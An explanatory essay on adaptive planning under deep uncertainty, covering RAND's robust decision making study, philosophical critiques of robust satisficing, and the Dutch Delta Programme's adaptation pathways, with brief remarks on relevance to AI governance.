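# Adaptive planning under deep uncertainty and goals without an endpoint: the record from water and climate policy, and what it offers AI governance

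## Can a goal without an endpoint guide decisions?

In adaptive planning, planners making long-term decisions commit to some measures now, watch how conditions develop, and leave later measures until they know more. Engineers and policy analysts have developed the approach over about twenty years for flood defences, river basins and coasts, where a structure can stand for a century and nobody knows how high the sea will be by the end of it. Two of the main methods are robust decision making (RDM), which uses a computer model to test strategies across a large number of possible futures, and dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP), which maps sequences of measures and the conditions for moving from one to the next. Such plans often serve an open-ended goal, which sets a standard to keep, a direction to move in or a process to protect, but no final state to reach.

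Some writers on the long-term future want a goal without an endpoint for civilization as a whole. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people in every generation have felt sure what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants have found them obviously wrong. On this view, it is better to aim at steady improvement, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopia, or at what MacAskill calls viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is.

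Critics reply that a goal of this kind can't guide decisions, because people can defend almost any policy in its name. For example, one camp wants to speed up AI development to cure disease and bring abundance sooner, while another wants to slow it down to build up security and the ability to coordinate first. Both can sincerely say they are making the world better. MacAskill uses this example against protopia, which he thinks gives no way to set priorities among many huge problems at once. But viatopia has no known destination either, so the same objection applies to his proposal.

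### What "vague" can mean

Calling a goal vague conflates three complaints, and one can apply without the others.

A restaurant owner tells the cook to keep prices down and diners happy. The owner can measure both every month, and the cook answers for the results. The instruction still doesn't help the cook choose between butter and margarine. The complaint here is that the goal does not rank the options.

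One complaint about goals without an endpoint is that it can be hard to check whether they have been met. Suppose a man resolves to keep an open mind. His resolution settles some of his choices, such as reading a newspaper he disagrees with, and he is clearly the one responsible for keeping it. But at the end of the year, neither he nor his friends can tell whether he has kept it.

Suppose four flatmates agree to keep the kitchen clean. Washing the pans is better than leaving them, and anyone can see the state of the sink. But nobody has been assigned a task or a day, so when the pans pile up, no one can be held accountable.

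Research on public agencies supports taking the word apart. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, drew on measures that Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey had built for United States federal agencies. Chun and Rainey treat ambiguity as the leeway that a goal allows for interpretation, and they distinguish three sorts:

- *Directive* ambiguity is leeway in turning a mission into instructions. They measured it by dividing the pages of regulations an agency issued by the pages of statute it administers, on the reasoning that a loose statute forces an agency to write more rules.
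- *Evaluative* ambiguity is leeway in judging progress. They took the share of an agency's performance indicators that were subjective, or that counted work done as opposed to results.
- *Priority* ambiguity is leeway in deciding which goals come first. They combined the number of long-term goals with the number of yearly targets.

These are crude proxies. Regulations can run long because the subject is technical, regardless of how clear the statute is. The evaluative scores have some support, since they correlated at 0.52 with the clarity grades that government auditors gave to the plans of 24 agencies. The three kinds of ambiguity also don't always rise together. Agencies without regulatory duties had less directive and evaluative ambiguity than others, but more priority ambiguity. Lee's analysis of 115 agencies found more evaluative and priority ambiguity in those that received more attention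 from Congress, the president and the media. That is only an association, but it fits the idea that goals stay vague because people disagree about them, not only because they were badly drafted.

Directive and priority ambiguity bear on ranking, and evaluative ambiguity bears on checking. None of the three corresponds closely to accountability. *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (Jung, 2009) later added ambiguity about time as a separate kind for individual programmes. This matters here because no one can be late in meeting a goal that has no date.

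A goal can have an endpoint and still be vague. In the late 1990s Sweden's parliament adopted a set of environmental quality objectives for the country to aim for within a generation. Edvardsson (2006), in *Rational Environmental Goals And Sustainable Planning*, assessed three of them against four criteria from Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, and found difficulties with the Swedish system. Under those criteria, a goal that people set in order to achieve it should be precise, evaluable, approachable (they are able to get closer to it) and motivating. A later critique, *National environmental objectives in Sweden* (2016), called the system too fuzzy for officials to implement from the top and too rigid for people to act on from below. So making a goal more precise can get in the way of the people who have to pursue it.

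### Standards, directions and processes

Flood protection shows how open-ended goals differ from endpoint goals and from one another. "Build this barrier by 2070" is an endpoint goal because the builders have met it once the barrier works.

"No flood more often than once in 1,000 years" is a *standard*, a goal of keeping performance above a level. It has no finishing date, because seas rise, ground sinks and embankments wear, so each generation of engineers has to meet it again. The standard allows a 0.1% chance of flooding each year, or about 9.5% over a century. Waiting for floods is a poor way to check whether a district meets it, because a district with ten times the permitted risk would still get through a decade dry about nine times in ten. Engineers therefore have to calculate whether the defences would hold against rare water levels, and the result is only as reliable as their model.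 A standard sorts options into those that pass and those that fail, so planners need another criterion, usually cost, to choose between two that pass.

"Less flood damage every decade" is a *direction*, a goal of getting more of something, in this case safety. Planners can use it to rank options on one scale, but not to decide when to stop or how much the next step is worth. Some targets that look like endpoints work this way in practice. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) cautiously defends goals that nobody can fully reach, such as Sweden's Vision Zero for traffic safety. An engineer who cannot bring road deaths to zero can still use the target to compare two designs for a junction.

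A *process goal* is a goal of keeping the ability to change course. A flood authority, for example, might keep a strip of land behind the embankment free of houses, so that a later generation can widen the embankment, and review its plan every few years. An inspector can check a goal this specific, and it rules out particular acts, such as granting a building permit on the strip. It does not determine how high the embankment should be today. If the goal is only to "keep our options open", it ranks very few choices, because building the houses would also create options for people who need homes.

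MacAskill's two everyday examples of aiming without a known destination fall on different sides of this line. Adventurers lost in the wilderness should move to higher ground, and they can do so because they can see and compare heights. A teenager who does not know what to do in life should get a good education to keep options open. That advice is sound until the teenager has to choose between medical school and a conservatory, because each keeps some options open and closes others. The critics' objection therefore applies to that choice but not to the adventurers.

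A standard with no end date can guide decisions. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a stylised analysis by Brown and colleagues of whether to expand the reservoirs that serve metropolitan Boston as the climate changes. The analysts required a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. They modelled how that chance depends on average rainfall and temperature, since more water is lost to evaporation and plants in warmer weather, then worked backwards to find the climates in which the existing reservoirs would fall short. The result was a single line on a chart, with "too dry" on one side and "wet enough" on the other.

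Given that line, the question worth climate scientists' time is which side of it Boston will be on. But Helgeson points out two drawbacks. "Too dry" doesn't distinguish a system that just misses the standard from one that misses it badly. The line also applies only to the analysts' initial policy of leaving the reservoirs as they are, so they would have to draw another line for any other policy.

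### Deep uncertainty

Choosing an end state would be easier if planners knew what was coming. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gave the definition of *deep uncertainty* that most of the field has used since. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the various outcomes are, or how to value them. RAND's current page on the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps the same three parts.

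With ordinary risk, by contrast, the odds are known. A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but can use the odds and the payout to work out the average result of any bet. An invented example shows what goes wrong when the odds are unknown. A town needs a sea wall. It can build a fixed wall sized for the official forecast, or pay more for a broad foundation that lets it raise the wall later. The figures are total costs over the century, in millions, including flood damage and rebuilding.

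| | Sea rises as forecast | Sea rises much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wall | 100 | 400 |
| Wall with room to grow | 120 | 180 |

If the forecast is right, the fixed wall saves 20 million. If it is wrong, the fixed wall costs 220 million more than the alternative. A planner who optimises for the forecast picks the fixed wall without considering that loss. If the chance of a fast rise were known, the choice would be easy, because the fixed wall is the better bet only when that chance is below one in twelve. But if one group of experts puts the chance at 2% and another at 20%, the first estimate favours the fixed wall and the second favours the alternative.

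Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't settle the choice, because the result depends on how much the town trusts each group. Equal weights give 11%, which favours the wall with room to grow. Trusting the first group three times as much as the second gives 6.5%, which favours the fixed wall. The town still has to choose, and the dispute is now about whom to trust rather than about the sea. If analysts decline to give odds, however, people who know less will supply their own, probably worse ones. That is a good reason to publish whatever is known about the odds, but it doesn't make a plan that depends on one exact figure any safer.

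Real forecasts fail in this way. Most passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price response of the ferry companies, and twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still had not reached the predicted numbers. Consulting more forecasters helps little if nobody can tell which ones are good. Lempert and colleagues recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another thought three hours would be a long day's work, and nobody in 1893 could have known which of them to plan around. Helgeson notes that overconfidence also does damage before any forecast fails, because planners who trust a projection too much draw up too narrow a set of options.

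Values belong in the definition because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Say everyone in the town accepts the 20% figure. The wall with room to grow is then cheaper by 28 million on average, but its broad foundation would bury a riverside meadow that isn't counted in the table. A resident who values the meadow at 40 million should want the fixed wall, and a neighbour who values it at 5 million should not. Measuring the sea won't settle their disagreement. An endpoint goal for a whole century has the further problem that the people who will live with the result cannot be asked now.

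Lempert and colleagues respond by looking for strategies that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and as judged by the different parties. They admit that this criterion is a choice and will not suit everyone. An entrepreneur who would risk much for great wealth, for example, may care more about the few futures with a huge gain. The criterion has a practical attraction for a group that has to act together, because people can sometimes agree on what to do without first agreeing on the forecast. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra 2014), a World Bank paper, builds on this idea.

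### Five questions to put to a plan

Planners have used open-ended goals on real rivers and coasts, so whether such goals can guide decisions is partly a question of fact. Five questions help show whether the goal affected the decisions in a given plan.

1. *What did the planners fix?* It may be a standard, a budget, a first measure or a date for review. If they fixed nothing, the complaint about ranking stands.
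2. *What did they leave open?* A plan that settles every measure in advance has an endpoint, whatever its authors call it.
3. *Which decision came out differently because of the method?* This is the hardest of the five to answer, because it takes a comparison with what the planners would have done anyway. An authority that wanted a barrier all along, and got one, has shown little about its method.
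4. *What would trigger a change?* A sea level or a rate of decline that someone measures gives outsiders a way to check the plan. A promise to "review as needed" does not.
5. *What happened in fact?* Accountability shows only here, in whether anyone took the readings, held the review and acted on it when the time came.

The Boston analysis answers some of these questions. It fixed reliability at 95%, left open how the city would get its water, and set a threshold that could serve as a trigger. But it is a stylised example that includes no decision by a water authority and no later history to compare with the model, so it cannot answer the third or fifth question.

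## RAND's 2003 study of the next hundred years

In 2003, Lempert and colleagues at RAND defined deep uncertainty and tried out a method for making decisions under it, called robust decision making (RDM). They asked what governments should do in the near term to secure both economic growth and a healthy environment for the rest of the twenty-first century. Analysts had already used parts of RDM in defence, education and environmental policy, but this was its first full application to a question on that timescale.

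Sustainable development is an open-ended goal, and people disagree about it in every way that makes uncertainty deep. Some, such as the Club of Rome in the 1970s, have argued that pollution and resource use will run into physical limits, while others, such as the economist Julian Simon, have argued that scarcity prompts people to invent ways around almost any limit. The two camps often also value wild nature differently, and no evidence available in 2003 could prove either wrong.

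### How RDM works

Instead of working out the best strategy for an agreed forecast, RDM analysts start from a strategy and look for the futures in which it would fail. They go through six steps, usually several times:

1. *Frame the problem.* The analysts list what the decision-makers can do, what they can't control, how the two interact, and how to score the results.
2. *Propose strategies.* These can include adaptive ones, with rules such as "tighten the limit if the lake gets dirtier".
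3. *Run each strategy in many futures.* A future is one set of guesses about everything outside the decision-makers' control. A computer can run anything from hundreds to millions of them.
4. *Find the failures.* The analysts look for the conditions under which a strategy does badly, which they now do with a technique called scenario discovery.
5. *Revise.* They change the strategy to deal with those conditions, or propose a new one, and run the futures again.
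6. *Show the trade-offs.* No strategy is likely to survive everything, so the analysts tell the decision-makers which futures each remaining candidate handles badly, and leave the choice to them.

Scenario discovery looks for the conditions that most failures share, because a full list of failures is too long to be useful. Suppose a clean-air plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. A statistical search might find that 170 of those failures fall among the 190 runs in which the economy grows by more than 3% a year and filters cost more than twice the expected price. Those two conditions together account for 85% of the failures, and the plan fails in about nine out of ten runs that meet both. A minister can then ask whether filters could really cost that much, or add a measure to bring the price down. Broader conditions would cover more of the failures but also more runs in which the plan works, so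 the search involves a compromise. In 2003 the RAND team did this with computer searches for bad cases and with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the variation in the results.

### The model and its scores

The team generated futures with an adapted version of Wonderland, a simple simulation in which growing populations and incomes add to pollution and innovation reduces it. Their version has two regions, a rich North (OECD members) and a poorer South (everyone else). It tracks income per head, births, deaths and the "carrying capacity" of the environment, which falls once pollution passes a threshold that nobody in the model can see until they have crossed it. The 43 uncertain inputs include growth rates, the cost of cutting pollution, the resilience of nature, and how much future governments will care about the environment. The team excluded values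 that did not fit past trends or the range of existing forecasts.

Much depends on the *decoupling rate*, the yearly fall in pollution per unit of economic output. If output grows by 3% a year and the decoupling rate is 1%, pollution rises by about 2% a year. If the two rates match, pollution stays level.

The team looked closely at one of the more detailed models, International Futures, which covers 162 countries. In its equations, markets and prices keep working all century, so a social collapse never occurs and analysts can't use the model to find out whether a policy would prevent one. Wonderland's simplicity also limited what the team could test. It leaves out education, for example, so they couldn't find out whether more schooling would help.

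They also chose four measures of doing well and scored every run on each. Two combine income per head with life expectancy, one for the North and one for the whole world. The other two are the same but add the state of the environment. All four are average yearly rates of improvement, with nearer decades counting for more. On the world measure without the environment, the twentieth century scores 2.1%, its second half 3.0%, and the 1930s and 1940s less than 1%.

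The team then compared strategies by their regret. For a given future and a given measure,

*regret of a strategy = best score that any strategy gets − score of this strategy*

If the best strategy would have brought improvement of 3% a year and the chosen one brings 2%, the regret is one percentage point, roughly the difference between the twentieth century as it was and a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s. Analysts can also divide regret by the best strategy's score to get relative regret, since falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. A strategy is robust if its regret stays small across many futures and on different measures of value.

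Measuring regret identifies the futures in which the choice of strategy matters. If every strategy does equally badly in some future, they all have zero regret there.

### Sixteen fixed strategies fail

The first strategies each added a fixed amount to the decoupling rate, through policies such as research funding and pollution taxes. The increase could be 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each of the two regions, North and South, giving sixteen combinations. "Stay the Course" added nothing, "Slight Speed-Up" added one point in each region, and "Crash Effort" added two in the North and four in the South.

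Across 121 combinations of growth and decoupling rates, Slight Speed-Up had little regret when the team counted only income and life expectancy in the North. When they scored the whole world and included the environment, it failed badly wherever the economic growth rate exceeded the decoupling rate. Crash Effort did well in those futures but wasted money in the ones where the problem would largely have gone away without it. Using a computer search, the team found that each of the sixteen strategies failed badly on at least one measure over a wide range of futures.

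A test on a handful of scenarios would have missed this. The Global Scenarios Group had described three families of futures: one where well-regulated markets cope, one where institutions break down, and one where people's values change. The team recreated one of each in Wonderland, and Slight Speed-Up did well in all three on all four measures. It even turned the breakdown scenario into something close to the market scenario. But the breakdown scenario lay near the edge of the region where Slight Speed-Up fails catastrophically, so slightly different assumptions would have reversed the result.

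### A milestone with a cost limit

Since no fixed amount of effort suited every future, the team turned to strategies that adjust. The simplest set a 2010 milestone that limited how far the growth rate could exceed the decoupling rate, and governments would adjust their policies every year to meet it. In the strictest version, "No Increase", decoupling had to keep pace with growth in both regions. This rule added no cost if technology was already achieving that, and otherwise it required governments to act.

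Strategies of this kind generally did better than the fixed ones, so the team had the computer search for No Increase's worst case. The computer found a future in which the South's economy could grow by 7.5% a year and nature could absorb nearly ten times the current pollution, but cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. In that future, sticking to the milestone wrecked the South's economy and scored −7% on the world measure that includes the environment. A strict milestone in the North and none in the South would have scored 6%, so No Increase's regret was 13 points.

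This future is far-fetched. In it, the wealth gap between North and South could be as large in 2100 as it was when the team was writing, but with the South richer. But it involves the kind of loss that opponents of strict environmental rules worry about, and No Increase also failed in less extreme versions of it.

The next strategy, "Safety Valve", kept the milestone but capped the cost of meeting it at 1% of GDP in each region. If the cost exceeded the cap in any year, governments would relax the milestone. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) presented the same device in *Shaping the Future*, a *Scientific American* article, as a way to make sure that emissions fall without excessive cost.

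Safety Valve's worst case shows that it can't always do both. In this future, growth is fast, technology is dirty, pollution controls are expensive, and people's health depends heavily on the environment. The cost goes over the limit, governments relax the milestone, and pollution grows until epidemics devastate the South. Safety Valve scores −10%. The best available strategy, which keeps to a looser milestone regardless of cost, ruins the Southern economy and still scores −2%, so Safety Valve's regret is 8 points. Governments in the model can act again once they notice environmental damage, but in this future they are slow to notice it, and the South's leaders give no weight to human health. The team called the scenario perverse but noted that such scenarios sometimes happen.

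### How likely would failure have to be?

The team stopped adding rules and asked how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify giving up Safety Valve. In a new sample of 2,278 futures, Safety Valve had a regret above 2% in 51. A firm milestone with no cost limit did best on average in those 51, so the team compared it with Safety Valve.

Let *k* be how many times more likely each of the 51 bad futures is than each of the other 2,227. A strategy's expected regret is then

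*(2,227 × G + k × 51 × B) ÷ (2,227 + k × 51)*

where *B* is its average regret in the bad futures and *G* its average regret in the others. Safety Valve has the lower expected regret until *k* reaches nearly 10. At that point, the 51 bad futures together carry a little under a fifth of the total probability.

Unusually, the team worked out which odds would change the decision instead of asking experts for the odds at the start. Someone who puts the chance of the bad futures at 1% and someone who puts it at 15% can both choose Safety Valve without settling their disagreement. But in the sea wall example, the two groups of experts had estimates on opposite sides of the break-even point. RDM can't remove a disagreement like that, but it can show people whether their disagreement affects the decision.

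The team also asked RAND experts, standing in for the parties to the debate, to think of surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The experts suggested a leap in technology, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing that earlier generations valued. None of these surprises made much difference in most of the futures tested, though the leap in technology lowered the break-even value of *k* to about five. Lempert and colleagues admitted that with more time, the group would undoubtedly have found a more damaging surprise.

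These odds all depend on the input ranges the team chose. If the team had allowed for even higher pollution-control costs, the share of bad futures in the sample and the break-even point would both have changed.

### What the study fixed and left open

None of the four measures sets a level of income or a state of the environment at which the work is finished. They give only a direction, but the team still used them to rank strategies. Safety Valve added two checks that anyone could have made in 2010: whether decoupling had caught up with growth, and whether the cost was within 1% of GDP. It left open which policies governments would use from year to year, how clean the economy would eventually become, and what later generations would decide once they knew more.

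The team ruled out the strategies using four specific measures, a list of alternatives and a rule for comparing them, all of which it chose itself. The goal "make progress" alone would not have ruled out any of them. People can therefore use an open-ended goal to rank options, but only after making choices that others might reject.

The study can't show whether RDM changes real decisions. The team had no particular government in mind, but imagined offering the analysis to gatherings such as United Nations environmental summits, and presented the work at a science forum held alongside the 2002 summit in Johannesburg. The fixed strategies and the milestones all relied on a faster decoupling rate, which a parliament can't simply vote for. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis had too little detail, and too little involvement from the people affected, to support policy recommendations. Planners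 on the Colorado River and the Louisiana coast later used RDM for their own decisions, and some writers now propose it for AI policy.

### Three measures, three choices

"Robust" can mean several things, and which strategy ranks first can depend on the meaning used. In this invented example, three strategies each get a score in four equally weighted futures, and higher scores are better.

| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Average | Largest regret | Futures scoring at least 45 |
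|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 110 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 4 |
| C | 85 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 66.25 | 35 | 3 |

The best scores in the four futures are 120, 110, 60 and 50. C falls short of them by 35, 30, 0 and 10, so its largest regret is 35. A's largest regret is 40, in the third future, and B's is 70, in the first.

Strategy A has the highest average. Strategy C's largest regret is the smallest of the three, so it is the choice under the *minimax regret* rule. Strategy B reaches at least 45 in the most futures.

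The right rule depends on what the scores mean and to whom, so arithmetic alone can't settle the choice. If the scores measure a region's food supply, and people go hungry below 45, B is the obvious choice. If they are the profits on one of a company's hundred similar but independent projects, A makes sense, because good results on other projects will make up for the bad ones. C may suit an official who expects people to ask later why she passed over a better plan.

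The minimum is a value judgement too. At 40, C ties with B. At 55, C wins outright, and at 100, A does.

The 2003 study had the same conflict. In a sample of 5,000 futures, Safety Valve usually had lower regret than the milestone strategies, but No Increase had the smallest maximum regret. An analyst applying minimax regret to that sample would have chosen No Increase, even though it had high regret in many more futures than doing nothing did. The searches for worst cases then reversed the ranking, with a maximum regret of 13 points for No Increase and 8 for Safety Valve. The reliability of a minimax choice therefore depends on how well the analyst has searched for the worst case.

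### Do probabilities come back in?

Philosophers have paid little attention to RDM. One exception is *Tough enough?* (2022), in which Mogensen and Thorstad examine *robust satisficing*, the advice to choose the strategy that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. They ask whether this advice relies on the probabilities it is meant to do without, and why strategies should be judged by whether they do "well enough".

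They agree that it seems unwise to rely on a single estimate of a risk when the evidence allows several, but under existing rules for handling a set of estimates, the choice can still depend on just one or two of them. Some rules permit a choice that only one estimate supports, even if all the others count against it. Others consider only the most pessimistic estimate, or only the two extremes. A natural alternative would be to ask how many of the estimates support each strategy.

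But counting requires weights. If the town in the sea wall example treats the experts' figures of 2% and 20% as equally likely to be right, it is using a single probability of 11%, even though it said the evidence could not supply one.

Counting futures raises the same problem. In the table, A scores at least 45 in two of the four futures, or 50%. If the analyst splits each of those two into ten slightly different versions, A scores at least 45 in 20 of 22, or 91%, though the world has not changed. It is hard to explain why the first count was fairer without judging how likely the futures are.

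Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the earlier work RDM draws on supports the suspicion. RDM researchers cite a rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966, which is to consider every possible assignment of probabilities and choose the option that comes out best on the largest share of them. Starr explicitly gave all the assignments equal weight. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed a measure of robustness based on the share of acceptable outcomes that can still be achieved after a first decision. They acknowledged that using it was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and scoring each as either acceptable or not.

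One could reply that the weights are not probabilities, because a weight on an estimate is a probability only if exactly one of the estimates is correct, and perhaps none is. On this view, people with incomplete evidence should have an incomplete opinion, which the whole range from 2% to 20% expresses better than any single number in it. Counting the estimates would then be like counting a committee's votes, which doesn't measure the chance that any member is right.

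Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this reply succeeds. Writers on RDM often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. RDM analysts also usually count futures, not estimates, and exactly one future will happen. In that case, Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to answer the charge that RDM brings probabilities in "via the back door".

The charge partly applies to the 2003 study. The calculation of expected regret treats all the futures within each group as equally likely, and a reader who learns that Safety Valve fails in about 2% of the sample could take that for a 2% chance. But the team used probabilities openly, calculating break-even odds and leaving decision-makers to judge the actual odds. In a 2000 study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology, Robalino and Lempert had similarly mapped which policy was better for different probabilities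 of severe climate damage and of the economy departing from textbook assumptions. Taxes and subsidies together were better when both probabilities were moderate or high.

### Why settle for good enough?

Choosing a robust option, meaning one supported by many estimates, doesn't require a threshold for acceptable performance. Starr's rule instead counts the estimates on which each option is the best. Defenders of robust satisficing have to explain why it is better to count the estimates on which an option is good enough.

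The economist Herbert Simon's reason for satisficing doesn't apply to RDM. In his example, a person looking for a flat views one at a time and takes the first that is good enough, because searching further takes time and effort. RDM analysts already have all the candidate strategies in front of them when they apply their criterion. The philosopher Michael Slote went further than Simon and argued that people may sometimes take a satisfactory outcome even when they could have a better one just as easily. Planners who followed Slote could pick a strategy that does worse than another in every future, as long as both meet the criterion. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, so that planners could still reject such a strategy.

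Their main argument for a pass mark comes from voting theory. They treat each estimate of the probabilities as a voter. Starr's rule then works like an election in which each voter picks one favourite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

Suppose 40% of voters want a carbon tax and 60% want a tax combined with a subsidy. The combined policy wins. If someone proposes two versions of it, one with a more generous subsidy, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version. With approval voting, most of those supporters would vote for both versions, so a combined policy would still win. This matters for planning because analysts can subdivide almost any policy. "Build a barrier" can become six barriers of different heights, and the result should not depend on how finely the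 options are divided.

The argument works only if the pass mark stays the same when the list of strategies changes. RDM analysts usually define "good enough" in terms of regret, which depends on the alternatives. If a strategy passes in a given future when its regret is at most 40, A and C pass in all four futures in the table. Adding a poor strategy, D, that scores 130 in the first future and zero in the others raises the best score in the first future from 120 to 130. C's regret there rises from 35 to 45, so C fails and only A still passes in all four. The minimax-regret choice also switches from C to A. With a fixed minimum score of 45, B wins with or without D.

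Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed minimum. Lempert and colleagues had favoured regret partly because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight, but Mogensen and Thorstad think it is much more important that a poor option not change the result. They also argue that regret is a bad guide to catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and no available policy could have prevented it, every strategy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

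A fixed minimum treats a near miss and a disaster alike, a weakness Helgeson noted in the Boston analysis. With a minimum score of zero, both strategies compared in Safety Valve's worst case fail, and the difference between −2% and −10% is lost, whereas regret preserves it. Planners who worry about catastrophe may want to look at both measures.

Approval voting may also not be the best system to copy. Other voting methods need no pass mark, and Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest obstacle to their defence of satisficing.

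RDM's developers could reply that they never meant to prescribe a rule. Lempert has described RDM as a way of framing problems, and its users sometimes compare the results of several rules. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that framing a decision requires some idea of what makes a decision good, because the analyst has to choose which information to emphasise. They also doubt that experience can settle the matter soon, since the method was only about twenty years old when they wrote and nobody can yet observe how choices made with it turn out over a century. For now, the case for robust satisficing depends mainly on whether its principles are convincing. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict on that, but they think RDM's proponents may be able to meet both challenges by revising parts of the standard account, including its use of regret to define what is good enough.

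## The Dutch Delta Programme

Many people in the Netherlands live and work below the level of the sea and the rivers, and the government wanted a planning method that could cope with a future climate it couldn't predict. Researchers there developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP), which the national Delta Programme adopted for flood protection and freshwater supply.

The government became interested because new forecasts had put its existing plans out of date. In 2006 the Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, published new national climate scenarios, and officials had to revise the regulations and long-term plans they had based on the previous set. Any plan tied to the 2006 scenarios would go out of date in the same way once KNMI revised them, as it later did. The Delta Programme (2024) has one section on KNMI's 2023 scenarios and another on updating the programme's own scenarios.

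The Dutch researchers asked how far the sea could rise before a dike no longer met its objective, rather than starting from a scenario for 2100 and asking what to build for it. The sea level at which the dike stops meeting its objective is its *adaptation tipping point*. At that point the dike can still be standing, but the chance of a flood is higher than the objective allows. The tipping point depends on the dike and the objective, so a new forecast doesn't change it. Planners need the forecast only to estimate when the sea will reach that level.

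### From an objective to a map

A DAPP analysis begins with a measurable objective. In one training example, low water stops shipping on an imaginary river, the Waas, for 29 days in an average year. "Keep the river navigable" is too vague to test, so the planners require that shipping stop for less than 2% of the year, or about seven days. They can also specify that a policy fails only if it misses the target several years in a row, so that one unusual summer isn't enough to count as failure.

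The planners then look for the conditions in which the present arrangements miss the target. They can use computer modelling, including the scenario discovery that RDM analysts use, or ask experts and residents. If nobody can quantify the limit, they may rank the options instead, for example by judging that a barrier would cope with more sea-level rise than a higher dike. They list the measures that could take over, work out the tipping point of each, and drop the ones that don't help much.

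The result looks something like a metro map. In an invented example, the sea beside a coastal district has already risen by 20 cm, and the present dike meets the flood standard up to a rise of 50 cm. The district's next step could be a higher dike or a storm barrier.

| Measure | Works up to a rise of | Time left at 5 mm a year | Time left at 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present dike | 50 cm | 60 years | 30 years |
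| Higher dike | 100 cm | 160 years | 80 years |
| Storm barrier | 150 cm | 260 years | 130 years |

Each measure on the map is a horizontal line, with sea level increasing from left to right. The line for the present dike ends at 50 cm, its tipping point. Circles mark the transfer stations, where the district can switch to the higher dike or the barrier. A scale along the bottom gives the sea level, and below it are two scales in years, one for each rate of rise. When a new forecast comes out, the planners redraw only the scales in years.

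A route through the map is an *adaptation pathway*. The district can go straight to the barrier or build the higher dike first, which delays the barrier by 50 to 100 years but means paying for two projects. To compare the routes, planners put a scorecard of each one's costs and benefits beside the map, as in the illustration in Uncertain Futures, an online guide to planning methods. The map itself shows which routes are closed. If the district lets people build houses against the dike, for example, nobody can widen it and the route through the higher dike closes, which planners call *lock-in*.

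The planners use the map to choose their first steps. Some serve the objective today, such as repairing the dike, and others keep later routes open, such as leaving a strip of land free behind it. The planners also decide which indicators to watch and which values should prompt a decision. They then carry out the first steps, monitor the indicators, and change lines when the readings warrant it. If something happens that the map left out, they redraw it. British planners took a similar approach on the Thames in the same years.

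### When the decision falls due

A transfer station marks the point by which the next measure has to be working, so someone has to decide on it earlier. A measure's *lead time* is the time between deciding on it and having it work.

*years left to decide = (tipping point − present level) ÷ yearly rise − lead time*

Suppose the replacement for the present dike has a lead time of 30 years, and the sea can rise another 30 cm before the tipping point. At 5 mm a year, that rise takes 60 years, so the decision can wait 30 years. At 10 mm a year, it takes 30 years, so the district has to decide now. At 15 mm a year, the district is already too late, because the present dike falls short of the standard after 20 years, 10 years before the replacement is ready.

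A sea level on its own therefore makes a poor trigger. At 5 mm a year, the district should decide when the rise reaches 35 cm, because the sea will rise another 15 cm during the 30 years of work. At 10 mm a year, it should decide at 20 cm. A district that expects a slow rise and writes "35 cm" into its plan can decide too late. Suppose the rise goes from 20 cm to 25 cm over ten years, and the rate then doubles to 10 mm a year. The trigger is still 10 cm away, but the tipping point is now only 25 years off, so the decision is already five years late. Ten years earlier, the district seemed to have 30 years left to decide.

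The district can protect itself by starting on design, permits and land purchase now. If these take up half of the lead time, it then has 15 years before it must commit to construction, even at 10 mm a year. Preparing usually costs far less than building, though the money is wasted if the rise slows and the district never needs the replacement. The same calculation applies to any measure that takes time to put in place, including a safeguard on an AI model.

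### Indicators that warn in time

A *signpost* is an indicator that planners watch, and a *trigger* is the value of that indicator at which a decision is due. A good signpost warns planners early enough for the next measure to be working before the tipping point, and it neither misses real changes nor raises false alarms.

Planners can choose signposts that measure the objective directly, such as the number of floods when the standard limits flooding. In a 2015 study of Dutch water management, Marjolijn Haasnoot of the research institute Deltares and colleagues argued that such signposts may be neither timely nor reliable, because they often depend on rare extremes. Under the 1-in-1,000-year standard, for example, planners can learn very little about the risk from a long spell without a flood.

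Haasnoot and colleagues found that other indicators could serve as signals, including some that are not part of any policy target. An average over many ordinary days varies less than a count of extremes, and causes of damage, such as sea level or river flow, can show a trend before the damage does.

Even averages are noisy over short periods. Suppose the yearly average sea level in the district typically strays from its trend by 2.5 cm, independently from year to year. A trend fitted to ten years of readings could easily be off by 5 mm a year, which is the difference between a decision that can wait 30 years and one that is due now. With 20 years of readings, the margin of error shrinks to about 2 mm a year. A district that wants that much certainty before acting should count those years of measuring in its lead time.

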